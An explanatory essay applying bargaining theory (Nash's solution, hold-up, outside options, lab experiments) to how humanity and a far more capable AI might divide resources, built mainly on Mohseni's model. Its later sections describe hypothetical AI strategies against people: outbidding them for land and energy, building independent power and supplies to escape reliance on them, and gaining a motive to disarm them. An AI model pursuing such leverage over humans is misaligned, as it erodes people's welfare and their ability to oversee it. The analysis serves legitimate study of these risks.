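# Does the human ability to adapt and augment itself preserve bargaining power against advanced AI?

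## What gives a party bargaining power?

Bargaining power is a party's ability to secure a large share of the gains from an agreement. Economists developed the theory for wage talks, trade treaties and sales between a lone buyer and a lone seller, but it applies whenever the division of resources depends on what each side could do if cooperation ended, even if no one negotiates. It may come to apply to people and artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than they are. Humans can learn, build institutions and make tools, and may one day enhance their own minds. Writers on AI disagree about whether these abilities would keep the human bargaining position tolerable. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson argued in 2022 that where AI complements human work, people stay indispensable and keep their bargaining power. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*,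 replies that AI may outgrow its need for people, and that bargaining will then protect only what people could retain if cooperation ended, which may be less than they had before AI. Adaptation might increase what people could retain, or make them useful for longer, but AI is improving at the same time, so the dispute is about how fast people can adapt compared with AI as well as about theory.

### Nash's solution

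Economists long held that theory could not settle how two bargainers would divide a gain. They attributed the split to a vague "bargaining ability" that nobody modelled. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, find the same view as late as 1944 in the work of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory.

In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), the mathematician John Nash assumed two highly rational people, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed of each other's tastes, and asked what each should expect to get. In his example, Bill and Jack each own a few things, such as a book or a pen, and have no money. If they fail to agree, each keeps his own things. What each side gets without an agreement is called the disagreement point, or threat point.

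Nash's 1950 paper lists conditions that a reasonable outcome should meet, leaving out the haggling. No other available deal should be better for both people. Two people in identical positions should do equally well. The outcome should not change if deals the pair would not have chosen are removed, or if either person's satisfaction is measured on a different scale. The only rule that meets all of these conditions is to choose the deal that maximizes the product of the two gains, measured from the disagreement point. Bill therefore swaps his book, whip, ball and bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife. On Nash's figures, Bill gains 12 units and Jack gains 5, but the two numbers can't be compared because each man's satisfaction is measured on its own scale.

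*The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994), the transcript of a seminar on Nash's Nobel prize, calls the condition about unchosen deals harder to defend than the others. It still gives a reason to accept the result, which is that two people playing rationally will reach the same solution if they take turns making offers and every refusal carries a small risk of ending the talks for good.

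Where the parties can pay each other in money, both make the same profit. This follows from the assumption of equal skill, and later theorists relaxed it by weighting the two gains unequally. The bargaining weight p is the fraction of the gains from agreement that goes to the AI, from 0 to 1. Let V be a total that humans and the AI can divide as they like, d_H and d_A their disagreement payoffs, and h the human share. The weighted solution is the h that maximises

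(h − d_H)^(1 − p) × (V − h − d_A)^p

At the maximum the human gain and the AI's gain stand in the ratio 1 − p to p, so that

h = d_H + (1 − p)(V − d_H − d_A)

In effect, each side receives its disagreement payoff and the two divide what is left. For example, if V = 100, d_H = 20 and d_A = 50, agreement creates a gain of 30. If the AI's share of that gain is p = 0.5, humans get 35 and the AI gets 65. If p = 0.9, humans get 23. As p approaches 1, the human payoff approaches 20, but it cannot fall below 20 because humans would then do better to refuse.

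Patience is the best-studied source of bargaining weight. Binmore and colleagues describe a model, published by Ariel Rubinstein in 1982, in which two players take turns proposing how to divide a prize, and delay makes the prize worth less to both. A player accepts any offer worth at least as much to them as refusing and waiting a turn, so a player who minds waiting less can hold out for more. When the time between offers is short, the players divide the prize in inverse proportion to the rates at which they discount the future. An AI that discounted delay at a ninth of the human rate would get nine-tenths of the prize (p = 0.9). If each round instead costs each player a fixed sum, the player with the lower cost gets all or nearly all of the prize, even if the difference in costs is slight.

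Attitudes to risk also matter. In the model in *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen, 2020), the more risk-averse player gets the smaller share. Mohseni uses p to represent patience, commitment and speed of action together, and assumes that it rises with AI capability.

### Disagreement point and baseline

Nash's 1950 paper covers only cases in which neither person can affect the other's welfare without consent. In its example, Jack cannot take Bill's box or break his bat. Bill's disagreement point, which is what he has if they make no deal, is therefore the same as his no-interaction baseline, which is what he would have if Jack had never existed. Bill would not accept a deal that left him worse off than that. For humans facing AI, the baseline is their position before advanced AI.

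The two benchmarks differ once one side can harm the other. If Jack can smash Bill's belongings when they fail to agree, Bill will accept a bad swap to avoid that outcome, which is now his disagreement point. Mohseni writes the human disagreement payoff as d_H = (1 − δ)b_H, where b_H is the baseline and δ is the fraction of it that people would lose if bargaining failed. Suppose that people in the example above had 40 before AI and would lose half of it, which gives the d_H of 20. With equal weights they accept 35, which leaves them 15 better off than with no deal but 5 worse off than if AI had never arrived. With p = 0.9 they accept 23 and are 17 worse off than if AI had never arrived. People lose in both cases even though no one fights, nothing is wasted, and both sides prefer the deal to no deal.

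By the same arithmetic, people would need a fallback of 30 to get their old 40 back if the weights are equal, and almost 39 if p = 0.9. Against an opponent with that much weight, people can therefore count on little more than what they could keep without a deal.

An AI could make δ positive without attacking anyone, by outbidding people for land, energy and materials and so shrinking what they would have left if cooperation stopped. Matthew Barnett, a critic of the pessimistic view whom Mohseni discusses, argues that an AI with no need of humans also has less reason to harm them. Mohseni partly agrees, since δ is zero and people keep their baseline if the AI can get what it wants without taking anything they have. The disagreement is therefore about whether AI systems would want the resources that people live on. Mohseni expects that they would if their goals are insatiable, meaning that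 extra resources are always useful to them, but accepts that this premise could be false.

The baseline matters here because the hopeful view is that people will be better off for having AI around. Mohseni does not claim that it is also the right standard of justice. A deal that leaves people slightly richer than before while the AI takes nearly all the gains might still be unfair under a theory of fair division.

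The AI's disagreement payoff, d_A, depends largely on its independence, meaning the fraction of its output that it could still produce without humans. A disagreement point differs from an outside option, an alternative that a party can take only by ending the negotiation for good.

### Threats

Nash's 1953 model of bargaining lets the parties choose their disagreement point. *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts* (Abreu and Pearce, 2007) describes this game in two stages. In the first, each party independently picks a threat, which is an action it will take if there is no agreement, and the two threats together determine the disagreement point. In the second, the parties divide the total by Nash's solution, starting from that point. The threats therefore affect the deal even though neither is carried out when the parties agree.

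Rearranging the split formula makes it easier to see which threats are worth making:

h = (1 − p)V + p·d_H − (1 − p)·d_A

Threats don't change V or p. People therefore want threats that make p·d_H − (1 − p)·d_A as large as possible, and the AI wants it as small as possible. Their interests in choosing threats are completely opposed, even though both want an agreement.

When both sides have equal bargaining weights, a threat helps the side making it if carrying it out would hurt the other side more. For example, if people threaten something that would lower their own disagreement payoff from 20 to 15 and the AI's from 50 to 30, the human share rises from 35 to 42.5. With p = 0.9, the same threat lowers the human share from 23 to 20.5, because people bear nine tenths of the drop in their own disagreement payoff and gain only a tenth of the drop in the AI's. At that weight, a threat helps people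 only if it would hurt the AI more than nine times as much as it would hurt them. The AI could gain from a threat that would hurt it eight times as much as it would hurt people.

All of this supposes that the parties would carry out their threats. Kuhn and colleagues point out that Nash's theory relies on an umpire to enforce commitments, and they quote Nash's explanation that carrying out a threat "will not be something A would want to do, just of itself". Humanity and a very capable AI may have no such umpire. A threat between them would then have to be credible, meaning that the party making it would still prefer to carry it out if the other side refused to yield. Binmore and colleagues apply this test throughout and let an opponent dismiss any threat that fails it as "mere bombast".

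*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) addresses how to pass the test. Someone who threatens to fight if attacked is only saying what they would do anyway. But a union that threatens to call a ruinous strike over a few cents would lose by striking, and everybody knows it. The union still has a motive to bind itself in advance, because a threat that works never has to be carried out. Schelling's general answer is to give up some freedom of choice in full view of the other side. For example, a buyer who values a house at $20,000 could make an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, forfeiting $5,000 if he does. Paying more than $16,000 would then leave him worse off than walking away, so a seller who knows of the bet can only take the $16,000 or lose the sale.

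Real bargainers use rougher versions of the bet. They stake a reputation they need for later deals, let an agent who won't bear the damage decide, or station troops where they cannot retreat. These devices work only if the other side sees and understands them, and each can be countered. The seller can offer the third party money to cancel the bet. Someone who expects a threat can act before it arrives, commit first, or make himself impossible to reach.

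Reputation can do much to make threats credible. In Abreu and Pearce's model, each bargainer has a small chance of being a stubborn type who follows a set strategy regardless of advantage. A rational player can then secure almost all of the payoff they would get in Nash's threat game by imitating a stubborn type that makes the right demand and carries out the right threat until the other side gives in. This result doesn't require an outside enforcer for the threats, but it still requires one to hold both sides to their final agreement.

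A more capable party does not always have more bargaining power. Schelling argued that intelligence, money and military strength "are by no means universal advantages", since a sophisticated negotiator has trouble seeming as obstinate as someone who really is obstinate, and a threat cannot deter an adversary too dim to grasp it. This is a good reason not to infer a p near 1 directly from an AI's test scores, but a weaker reason for human optimism. Schelling also imagined a society in which only the members of one cult can swear a binding oath, which gives them an advantage over everyone else. AI systems might gain a similar advantage. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* includes, among the abilities that AIs might develop, the use of interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, to make commitments verifiable. People cannot open their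 own minds to inspection in that way, so they would have to rely on laws, reputations and physical arrangements to back their commitments.

### Humanity and the AI as parties

Humanity does not bargain as a single body, and "the AI" stands for many systems, copies and versions. Mohseni argues that a two-party model can still apply if the two populations can have different preferences, each can affect how the other fares, and the division of resources depends on what would happen if they stopped cooperating. Preferences here summarise what the members of a population reliably do, so the model does not depend on whether AI systems have an inner life.

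Nash's original assumptions are stronger, and full information is the least realistic of them. Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025) that information failures are especially likely between AI and humans because AI capabilities are hard to measure and AI systems are hard to interpret. Two sides that misjudge each other can miss a deal that both would have preferred. Goldstein's analysis concerns AI with broadly human capabilities, and humans would presumably find AI harder to measure as the gap between their capabilities widened.

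Treating humanity as one party also assumes that people act together, and the human share depends heavily on that assumption. Suppose the AI needs some input and several identical groups of people can each supply all of it. Every group would take any payment above its disagreement payoff, so the groups undercut one another until the price falls to that level. Mohseni proves that this happens however much the AI depends on the input. The AI loses nothing if one group refuses, so it gains nothing from agreeing with that group in particular, whereas a united humanity with equal weight could claim half of the 30 in the example. Competition among AI systems for human partners would raise the human share.

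Division within a side can strengthen it in some respects. Schelling describes union leaders who stir up their members before wage talks until the leaders could not accept a low offer, which makes the union's position firmer. The tactic works only if the members will all strike together, and it does not help workers whom the employer can replace one at a time.

If AI remains a tool with no goals of its own, the second party is the group of people who control it, and everyone else bargains with them. The same formula applies, with the controllers' fallback in place of d_A, and a deal can still leave the weaker side below its baseline.

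## When does investing in yourself get you a better deal?

People invest in adaptation before they bargain over its results. By then they have already spent years learning a skill or money on a power grid that runs without AI, and the bargaining formula does not include what they spent. The investment can therefore improve the human share only by raising the total V that the two sides divide, raising the human fallback d_H or lowering the AI's fallback d_A. These changes do not all increase the human share at the same rate, and an investment that greatly increases the total can still leave the people who make it worse off.

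### Hold-up

Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978) illustrate the danger with a printing press in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*. The owner installs the press for a publisher who has agreed to pay $5,500 a day. Running it costs $1,500 a day and its purchase price works out at $4,000 a day, so the owner just breaks even. Once the press is installed, moving it elsewhere would bring in only $1,000 a day after running costs, and the best offer from another local publisher is $3,500 a day before running costs. The first publisher can claim hard times and cut the payment almost to $3,500, and the owner will still do better to accept than to refuse. That costs the owner almost $2,000 a day. Without the second publisher, the owner could lose up to $3,000 a day.

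Economists call this hold-up, when one party uses another's sunk investment to extract better terms afterwards. It can happen in a competitive market, because the press owner may have many possible customers before choosing a site and only one or two afterwards. The economist Oliver Williamson called this "ex post small numbers opportunism" in 1975. In the standard industrial case, described in Klein's *Asset Specificity and Holdups* (2009), Fisher Body built capacity partly tailored to General Motors, which could then have demanded a lower price by threatening to stop buying car bodies. Theoretical models often assume that the buyer would capture half the value of the tailored capacity. A supplier who expects this will invest less, so both firms lose.

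A contract can help, but Klein and colleagues point out that it is expensive to list every contingency in advance, and slow and expensive to go to court. The firms could instead merge, or rely on each other's fear of losing future business.

Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart in 1986, and Hart and John Moore in 1990, developed a theory of who should own the equipment. *Asset Ownership and Investment Incentives Revisited* (1999) sets out their reasoning. Because the partners cannot prove to a court how much each has invested, they can always reopen their contract. They then divide the revenue by Nash's solution with equal weights, so each gets what they could earn alone plus an equal share of the rest. Owners have more reason to invest because they could keep using the equipment if the partnership ended, and so would keep more of the value of their own investment.

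In the paper's example, a skipper and a chef can earn 80 by running a luxury cruise together. At a personal cost of 11, the skipper can study charts and plan a better route, which raises the revenue to 100. If he owns the yacht, he could also sail without the chef and earn 50, or 60 with the better route, while she could earn 20 elsewhere. If the chef owns it, she could earn 50 without him, and he could earn only 20 elsewhere whether or not he had studied the charts. They split the gains from working together equally. If the skipper owns the yacht, studying the charts raises his payoff by 15, from 55 to 70, so he does it. If the chef owns it, studying the charts raises his payoff by only 10, from 25 to 35, so he doesn't do it, even though the cruise would have earned 20 more.

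### Three human investments

The same reasoning applies to humans facing AI, but with unequal bargaining weights. In the earlier example, V = 100, d_H = 20, d_A = 50 and p = 0.9, so humans get 23. Suppose humans can spend 10 on one of three projects.

They could learn to work so well with this particular AI that the total rises to 150. Economists call this a relationship-specific investment, because the skill is useless if cooperation ends. The human share would rise from 23 to 28, while the AI would receive an extra 45 without spending anything. People would be spending 10 to gain 5, so they decline, although the two sides together would have been 40 better off.

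They could instead learn to grow food and run hospitals without AI, which raises d_H from 20 to 35. This is a general investment, meaning it keeps its value if cooperation ends. The human share rises by 13.5 to 36.5, which is more than the cost of 10, so people make the investment. But it doesn't increase total output, so the two sides together are 10 worse off.

Or they could spend the 10 on keeping control of something the AI would need if it had to manage alone, which would lower d_A from 50 to 30 but raise the human share by only 2.

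People receive 1 − p of each unit they add to the total, p of each unit they add to their own fallback, and 1 − p of each unit they take from the AI's fallback. At p = 0.9, a relationship-specific investment must raise the total by more than ten times its cost before people gain from it, while an investment in their fallback must raise that fallback by only about 1.1 times its cost. With equal weights, the relationship-specific investment is the better choice. Raising the total V to 150 brings people 25, while raising their fallback d_H to 35 brings them 7.5, which is less than it costs.

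Many skills are useful both with AI and without it. If a skill adds the same amount to V and to d_H, people receive its full value whatever p is, because 1 − p and p add up to 1. Even a small portable part can make an investment worthwhile. Suppose people could keep 6 of the first project's extra 50 if cooperation ended. Their share would then rise by 10.4 instead of 5, which would cover the cost of 10. People facing a strong AI can therefore be both productive and independent, as long as they can take part of what they learn with them.

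The AI also loses when people decline a productive investment, so it might offer to pay part of the cost. If it paid 6 of the 10 in advance, people would gain 1 on net and the AI would gain 39. This works if the AI can check that people spend the money as agreed. A promise of a larger share later is worth less to them, since the AI could renegotiate once they had learned the skill.

A fallback can be worth building even if nobody uses it. Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, observes that better-educated women tend to get better deals within their marriages, partly because they could find paid work, whether or not they choose to. Muthoo also warns that if both partners keep improving their prospects outside the marriage, they may come to prefer divorce. In the example above, cooperation stops being worthwhile once d_H exceeds 50, because the two fallbacks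 then add up to more than the total. People would be better off at that point, since living on 50 without the AI is better than receiving 23 with it.

### Alternatives that end the talks

These returns assume that each side can live on its fallback while the talks continue. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) showed that Nash's solution matches the result of alternating-offers bargaining only if the modeller picks the right disagreement point. It is often wrong to use what a party could get by leaving for good.

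Muthoo explains the difference between inside and outside options with a house sale. Aruna would sell her house for £50,000 or more, and Mohan would pay up to £70,000. If they are equally patient, they settle on £60,000. The pleasure of living in the house while she haggles is Aruna's inside option, and the more she enjoys it, the better her price. A firm offer from another buyer is an outside option, because she can take it only by giving up on Mohan. If that offer is £59,000, Mohan can ignore her threat to accept it, since she would rather have his £60,000. An offer of £65,000 makes the threat credible, so Mohan has to match it, but he need not pay more than a penny above it.

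Under the outside option principle, a party's ability to leave the talks for an alternative changes the deal only if the alternative is better than what that party would have got from bargaining anyway. The party then gets the value of the alternative, and the other side keeps the rest.

Suppose that people and the AI produce nothing while they bargain, and that each side can get its alternative (20 for people, 50 for the AI) only by leaving for good. With equal weights, each side gets 50. Raising the human alternative from 20 to 35 doesn't change this, because 35 is still less than 50. With p = 0.9, bargaining alone would give people only 10. They would rather leave with 20, so the AI has to give them 20. If their alternative rises to 35, the AI has to give them 35, and they gain the full increase of 15.

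The table shows how much each project would add to the human share, before subtracting its cost of 10.

| Project | Fallback lasts during talks, p = 0.5 | Fallback lasts during talks, p = 0.9 | Alternative ends talks, p = 0.5 | Alternative ends talks, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise V from 100 to 150 | 25 | 5 | 25 | 0 |
| Raise the human alternative from 20 to 35 | 7.5 | 13.5 | 0 | 15 |
| Lower the AI's alternative from 50 to 30 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

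The principle therefore barely changes the advice for people facing a very strong AI. They should still invest in what they could do without it, and they have even less reason to make the partnership more productive. The principle matters much more when the two sides are closely matched, because improving an alternative is then wasted if people would never prefer it to the deal.

Which columns apply depends on whether people could stop cooperating for a time and then resume. Wickelgren (2004), in *On the Misuse of the Nash Bargaining Solution in Law and Economics*, distinguishes reversible from irreversible threats in this way. In one example, a court orders a mining company to restore a farmer's topsoil at a cost of $30,000, although the farmer values the work at only $8,000. If they split the difference, the company pays the farmer $19,000 to drop the demand. But once the company restores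 the soil, the farmer has nothing left to sell, so the company can offer $8,000 and wait. A coal supplier that can make a customer keep buying every month is in a stronger position than the farmer, because it earns money while they negotiate.

Being able to run farms and hospitals without AI for a year would help people during a standoff, much like the monthly coal sales. Destroying the data centers for good would be a permanent separation, like restoring the topsoil. Stockpiles and spare capacity for use during a standoff can therefore get people a better deal even when permanent separation would be worse than agreement. Muthoo mentions that Margaret Thatcher's government had Britain's Coal Board build up a year's worth of coal before its confrontation with the miners' union, which made a strike easier to sit out.

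The outside option principle also depends on who may leave, and when. Binmore and colleagues derive it for face-to-face talks, in which a party can leave only after hearing and refusing an offer, so the other side always has a last chance to save the deal. They contrast this with markets where people make binding deals quickly by telephone, and a caller can make a final offer and hang up if it is refused. Theory then allows outcomes in which the other side believes the threat to leave and outcomes in which it doesn't. *Strategic Negotiations and Outside Options* (Cunyat, 1998) reviews a model in which either side can walk out after any refusal, including a refusal of its own offer. Even an alternative worth nothing can then change the result. Dealings with a fast AI may look more like the telephone market, which makes the exact figures in the last two columns less reliable.

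Rival partners also make the outcome harder to predict. *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle* examines a patient seller facing two buyers. If the buyers value the goods at 100 and 60, the outside option principle predicts a price of 60, but the paper's result allows any price from 50 to 100.

### What people do in experiments

Ken Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton published the best-known test of the outside option principle in 1989. Wickelgren reports that they recruited students at the London School of Economics who had no exposure to bargaining theory. A player could leave for an alternative payment only when responding to an offer. If players follow Nash's solution and split the difference, every improvement in a player's alternative helps that player, whereas under the outside option principle an improvement helps only once the alternative is worth more than the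 bargained share. The outside option principle predicted the results much better than Nash's solution did.

In *Reference points in sequential bargaining*, Brekke, Ciccone and colleagues repeated the test with students in Oslo in 2021 and 2022. Pairs divided a pie of 80 units, which shrank by 10% after each round without agreement. Each player had an alternative worth 20 or 60 units, and if one player took it, the other got nothing. When both had 20, responders got about 47% of the pie. When the responder had 60 and the proposer had 20, responders got 70%, a little less than the 75% their alternative was worth.

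These results agree with the outside option principle, but they support it less strongly than the 1989 experiment does, because alternatives of 20 and 60 add up to the whole pie and splitting the difference would also give the stronger player 75%. Both theories predict that responders with an alternative of 20 would receive a quarter of the pie when facing proposers with 60. Those responders instead averaged 52% when the experimenters assigned the alternatives at random, and 42% when players earned them in a decoding task. Players also walked out more often than theory predicts, ending 26% of the games with random alternatives and 41% of those with earned ones.

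*Investment in Outside Options as Opportunistic Behavior* (Morita and Servátka, 2018) reports an experiment closer to the situation of people facing a very strong AI. A seller could spend 10 tokens on an alternative before a buyer made a take-it-or-leave-it offer for dividing 100 tokens. A selfish buyer would offer nothing to a seller without an alternative and would only match the alternative of a seller who had one, so investing should raise the offer by the alternative's full value.

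Buyers were more generous than that, and the investment returned much less. When the alternative was worth 25 tokens, offers averaged 38 tokens to sellers who had not invested and 40 to those who had. The averages were 38 and 44 when it was worth 35, and 45 and 56 when it was worth 65. The two smaller alternatives therefore raised the average offer by less than the 10 tokens they cost. The largest was more useful, partly because a seller could reject the offer and take 65 instead. The share of sellers who invested rose from 44% to 57% and then 84% as the alternative grew.

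Some of the missing return came from buyers' resentment. In a second experiment, buyers offered an average of 58 to sellers who had chosen to buy the alternative worth 65, but an average of 65 when a computer had assigned it to them. So preparing to leave can reduce goodwill. Anbarci and Feltovich (2017) also find that people respond less to their bargaining position than theory predicts.

All of these experiments paired people with other people, and the buyers' generosity gave the other side some of what an alternative would otherwise have secured. Developers might train an AI to be similarly generous. But people with no alternative could not count on an offer of 38 out of 100 from an AI that cared only about its own payoff, so an alternative would be worth more to them than these results suggest.

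### Ownership can discourage investment

The outside option principle can also overturn Grossman, Hart and Moore's conclusions about ownership. De Meza and Lockwood (1998), in *Does asset ownership always motivate managers*, find that those conclusions hold if managers can pursue other work while they negotiate. If taking another job ends the talks, it can be better if a manager with an important investment to make does not own the assets involved.

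Under this rule, the skipper and the chef behave in the opposite way. If the skipper owns the yacht, he could earn 50 by sailing alone, or 60 after studying the charts. Both are more than half of what the cruise would earn, so his alternative sets his pay. He doesn't do the research, because it would raise his pay by 10 and cost him 11. If the chef owns the yacht, her alternative of 50 sets her pay and the skipper gets the remainder, which is 30 without the research and 50 with it. He does the research because the whole increase of 20 goes to him.

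People facing a very strong AI are like the skipper who owns the yacht. They are paid only what their alternative is worth and the AI receives the rest, so they have no reason to raise V. But owning less wouldn't necessarily make them better off. The skipper gets 50 if he owns the yacht and does no research. If the chef owns it, the skipper does the research and ends up with 39 after paying for it. De Meza and Lockwood's result is about which arrangement leads to productive investment, and the party that invests more under that arrangement may still be poorer.

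In principle, people could receive the remainder. Suppose the weights are equal and the AI could leave with 80. It would then get 80 of the 100. If people raised the total to 150, they would keep the whole increase, since the AI's half would be 75, still less than 80. With p = 0.9, however, bargaining alone would give people only 15 of the 150, which is less than their own alternative of 20. They would get 20 both before and after the investment, and the AI would take all of the extra 50. So when the AI has a good alternative, people gain from investing only if the AI is not also a strong bargainer.

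Laboratory tests support the direction of the theory's predictions more than their size. Sonnemans, Oosterbeek and Sloof (2001), in *On the Relation between Asset Ownership and Specific Investments*, compared payoffs that served as threat points with payoffs that served as outside options. Theory predicts that raising the payoff an investor gets without a trade leaves investment unchanged in the first case and may reduce it in the second. The results supported this in relative terms, although people invested more on average than predicted. *Specific investments, holdup, and the outside option principle* (2004) tests the case in which the other party's alternative sets the deal and the investor receives the remainder. Investment still fell short of the efficient level. When the alternative was too weak to affect the deal, hold-up did less damage than theory predicted.

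*Asset Ownership and Investment Incentives Revisited* adds a complication that could matter a great deal with AI. Suppose the skipper also improves the keel, which raises his total cost to 16 and makes the yacht worth 10 more to whoever owns it. If the chef owns the yacht, his work raises her alternative from 50 to 60. He gains only 10 from the investment, less than his cost, so he doesn't make it. If he owns the yacht, his alternative rises from 50 to 70, so he invests. The original case for ownership therefore applies again when part of an investment stays in an asset that someone else controls.

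People who teach an AI their skills, or record their methods where it can use them later, may be improving the AI's fallback. Suppose an investment raises V by 50 but also raises the AI's fallback by 30. If both sides can live on their fallbacks during the talks, the human share at p = 0.9 rises by 2, compared with 5 if the AI's fallback had not changed. With equal weights, it rises by 10 instead of 25.

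### Hold-up of the AI side

An AI, or the company that controls it, can also sink money into assets that depend on human cooperation. Klein and colleagues note that the press owner can hold up the publisher too, by inventing breakdowns or threatening to remove the press. The threat is credible even if carrying it out would break the contract, because a newspaper loses heavily from a short interruption. They suggest this helps explain why newspaper publishers generally own their presses and book publishers don't. Book publishers are less vulnerable because a book's printing can be delayed or moved to a press almost anywhere in the country.

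A data center resembles the newspaper. Its owner cannot easily move it, and it earns nothing without electricity, cooling and spare parts. The people who supply these could ask for more once it is running. Voters who block a data center before construction have a different kind of power, because the developer has sunk little money into the project and can try elsewhere.

Suppose the AI commits resources it could have used alone to equipment that works only with human help, and its fallback drops from 50 to 30 as a result. The human share rises by 10 if bargaining weights are equal, but by only 2 if the AI's weight, p, is 0.9. People spend nothing to get this gain, and they would also receive 1 − p of anything the equipment added to the total. At p = 0.9, people lose nine tenths of the return on their relationship-specific investments to hold-up, while the AI loses only a tenth of the return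 on its own. If the AI spent 10 on raising V from 100 to 150, it would keep 45 of the extra 50, so it would go ahead.

The AI could also protect itself. Klein and colleagues expect firms that fear hold-up to keep standby facilities, hold larger stocks and choose equipment that they can use with other partners, even where this would otherwise be wasteful. The AI might similarly build its own power plants, store spare parts and spread its operations across several countries. These precautions use up resources, but they raise d_A in every later bargain. People who exploit the AI's sunk costs to get better terms could therefore give it a reason to become less dependent on them before the next round.

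## How much can humans demand from a far more capable AI?

The examples so far assumed a fallback of 20 for people and 50 for the AI. In practice, both would depend on technological facts, such as how much an AI could produce alone and how much damage each side could do to the other. In a model from November 2026, Mohseni derives the fallbacks from such facts and works out when people would end up better off than they were before AI.

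### The model

Humans and the AI divide one unit of resources, such as land, energy and materials. Humans get a share x and the AI gets 1 − x. The human payoff is

u_H(x) = 1 − e^(−sx)

where s is the productivity of resources in human hands. The curve rises steeply and then flattens, so the first resources people receive matter much more to them than the last. Before AI, people had all the resources and a productivity of 1, which gave them a baseline payoff of 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. AI raises their productivity. They reach their old payoff when sx = 1, so the share they need to match their pre-AI position is 1/s. If AI makes people ten times as productive, a tenth of the resources is enough.

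The AI has a goal, and its capability κ (kappa) is the amount of goal output it gets from each unit of resources. It works at full productivity only if people receive a minimum share, which supports the labor, institutions and infrastructure the AI relies on. Below that minimum, its productivity drops to a fraction θ (theta) of the full level, and this fraction measures its independence. The AI can produce nothing without people if θ = 0, and it loses no productivity without them if θ = 1.

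As before, people lose a fraction δ (delta) of their baseline if bargaining fails. The AI may also lose something, because people might cut off its power or wreck its equipment. This loss is a fraction γ (gamma) of κ, the amount the AI would produce with all the resources at full productivity. The AI's fallback is therefore κ(θ − γ). The two sides then settle by Nash's weighted solution, with weight p for the AI.

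### The most an uncaring AI would accept

Suppose the AI gives no weight to human welfare. If people receive at least the minimum share, the AI produces κ(1 − x), so it prefers a deal to no deal if

κ(1 − x) > κ(θ − γ)

Capability appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves x < 1 − θ + γ. People are above their baseline only if x is more than 1/s. If we ignore the minimum share that keeps human labor going, a deal can satisfy both sides only if

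1/s < 1 − θ + γ

The right-hand side measures human leverage as the part of the AI's output that depends on people plus the part that people could destroy. For example, if s = 10, people need a tenth of the resources. An AI with θ = 0.8 would give up as much as a fifth to keep their cooperation, so a deal that meets this need is possible even if people can't threaten the AI. At θ = 0.95 it would give up only a twentieth, which is too little unless γ exceeds 0.05.

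When γ is zero, the condition doesn't contain κ. An AI a thousand times more capable, but no more independent, would accept the same division, because greater capability multiplies what it could produce alone and what it could produce with people by the same factor. A large gap in capability therefore doesn't by itself ruin the human bargaining position. Mohseni expects more capable AI to be more independent too, but this is an assumption, not a result of the model.

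Human threats do weaken as the AI becomes more capable. If people could destroy 10 units of output, γ would be 0.1 against an AI with κ = 100 but only 0.01 against one with κ = 1,000. Human destructive power would have to grow as fast as the AI's output to keep γ constant. A deal that rests on threats alone also leaves the AI worse off than if people did not exist, which gives the AI a motive to disarm them.

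### The deal people would get

The condition shows that a good deal is possible, but not which deal the two sides would reach. That depends partly on what happens if bargaining fails, and this example assumes that people would then lose half their baseline, still with s = 10, θ = 0.8 and γ = 0. The AI would accept a human share of up to 20%, and people need 10%. With equal weights they get about 10.5%, just enough. Once p rises above about 0.54, they get less than they need. At p = 0.9 they receive 5.3%, which gives them 65% of their old payoff. As p approaches 1, their share falls to 3.8%, and they are only as well off as they would be without a deal.

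Mohseni proves more generally that as p approaches 1, the human payoff approaches the larger of the human fallback and what people get from the minimum share that keeps them working. If both are below the pre-AI baseline, people end up worse off even when the AI depends on them completely.

Bargaining weight could therefore hurt people long before the AI stops needing them. Mohseni traces an illustrative path on which κ, θ, δ and p all rise together while s stays at 3. A good deal remains possible until θ reaches two thirds, but people fall below their baseline when θ is only about a third, because p has risen to about 0.6 by then. This order depends on how fast each parameter rises, and Mohseni's speeds are invented.

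To cover more cases, Mohseni solved the model for 16,384 combinations of parameters, with γ fixed at zero. Capability ranged from 1 to 10,000, human productivity from 1.5 to 100, and θ, δ and p each from 0 to 1. The condition for a mutually good deal was met in 62.3% of combinations, but an uncaring AI and humanity reached such a deal in only 36.8%. The AI's bargaining power explains the difference. People came out ahead in 99.6% of combinations where θ was below 0.3 and both δ and p were below 0.4, but in only 4.1% of those where θ was above 0.8 and both δ and p were above 0.7. These percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose and are not probabilities.

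Competition among AI systems would help people bargain. If several systems bid for human partners, the winner has to offer people the full value of their cooperation, a share of 1 − θ. In the example this is 20%, twice what people need. But copies of one model might bargain as a single party, and even fierce competition can't raise the share above 1 − θ, which falls to zero as the AI becomes independent of people.

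### Where adaptation enters

People in the model take s, θ, γ, δ and p as given and do not choose how much to adapt. But each kind of adaptation would change at least one of these numbers.

Better tools, medicine or crops that let people live well on fewer resources would raise s, and so would enhanced minds that used resources better. Learning to supply something the AI can't produce for itself would keep θ down. Control over power stations or chip factories might raise γ. Farms and hospitals that can run without AI would lower δ. Acting faster, waiting longer or negotiating as a single group would lower p.

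The table shows how some of these changes would affect the human payoff in the example above, ignoring the minimum share. Each entry is the payoff as a percentage of its pre-AI level.

| Change | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 | p close to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 103% | 65% | 50% |
| Double human productivity (s from 10 to 20) | 126% | 79% | 50% |
| Double the AI's reliance on people (θ from 0.8 to 0.6) | 126% | 79% | 50% |
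| Gain the power to destroy a fifth of full AI output (γ from 0 to 0.2) | 126% | 79% | 50% |
| Halve what people lose without a deal (δ from 0.5 to 0.25) | 111% | 85% | 75% |

For a given δ and p, the human payoff depends only on productivity, s, multiplied by leverage, 1 − θ + γ, which combines reliance and threats. Doubling productivity therefore has the same effect as doubling leverage. The two are complements, and if leverage is zero, no amount of productivity will help.

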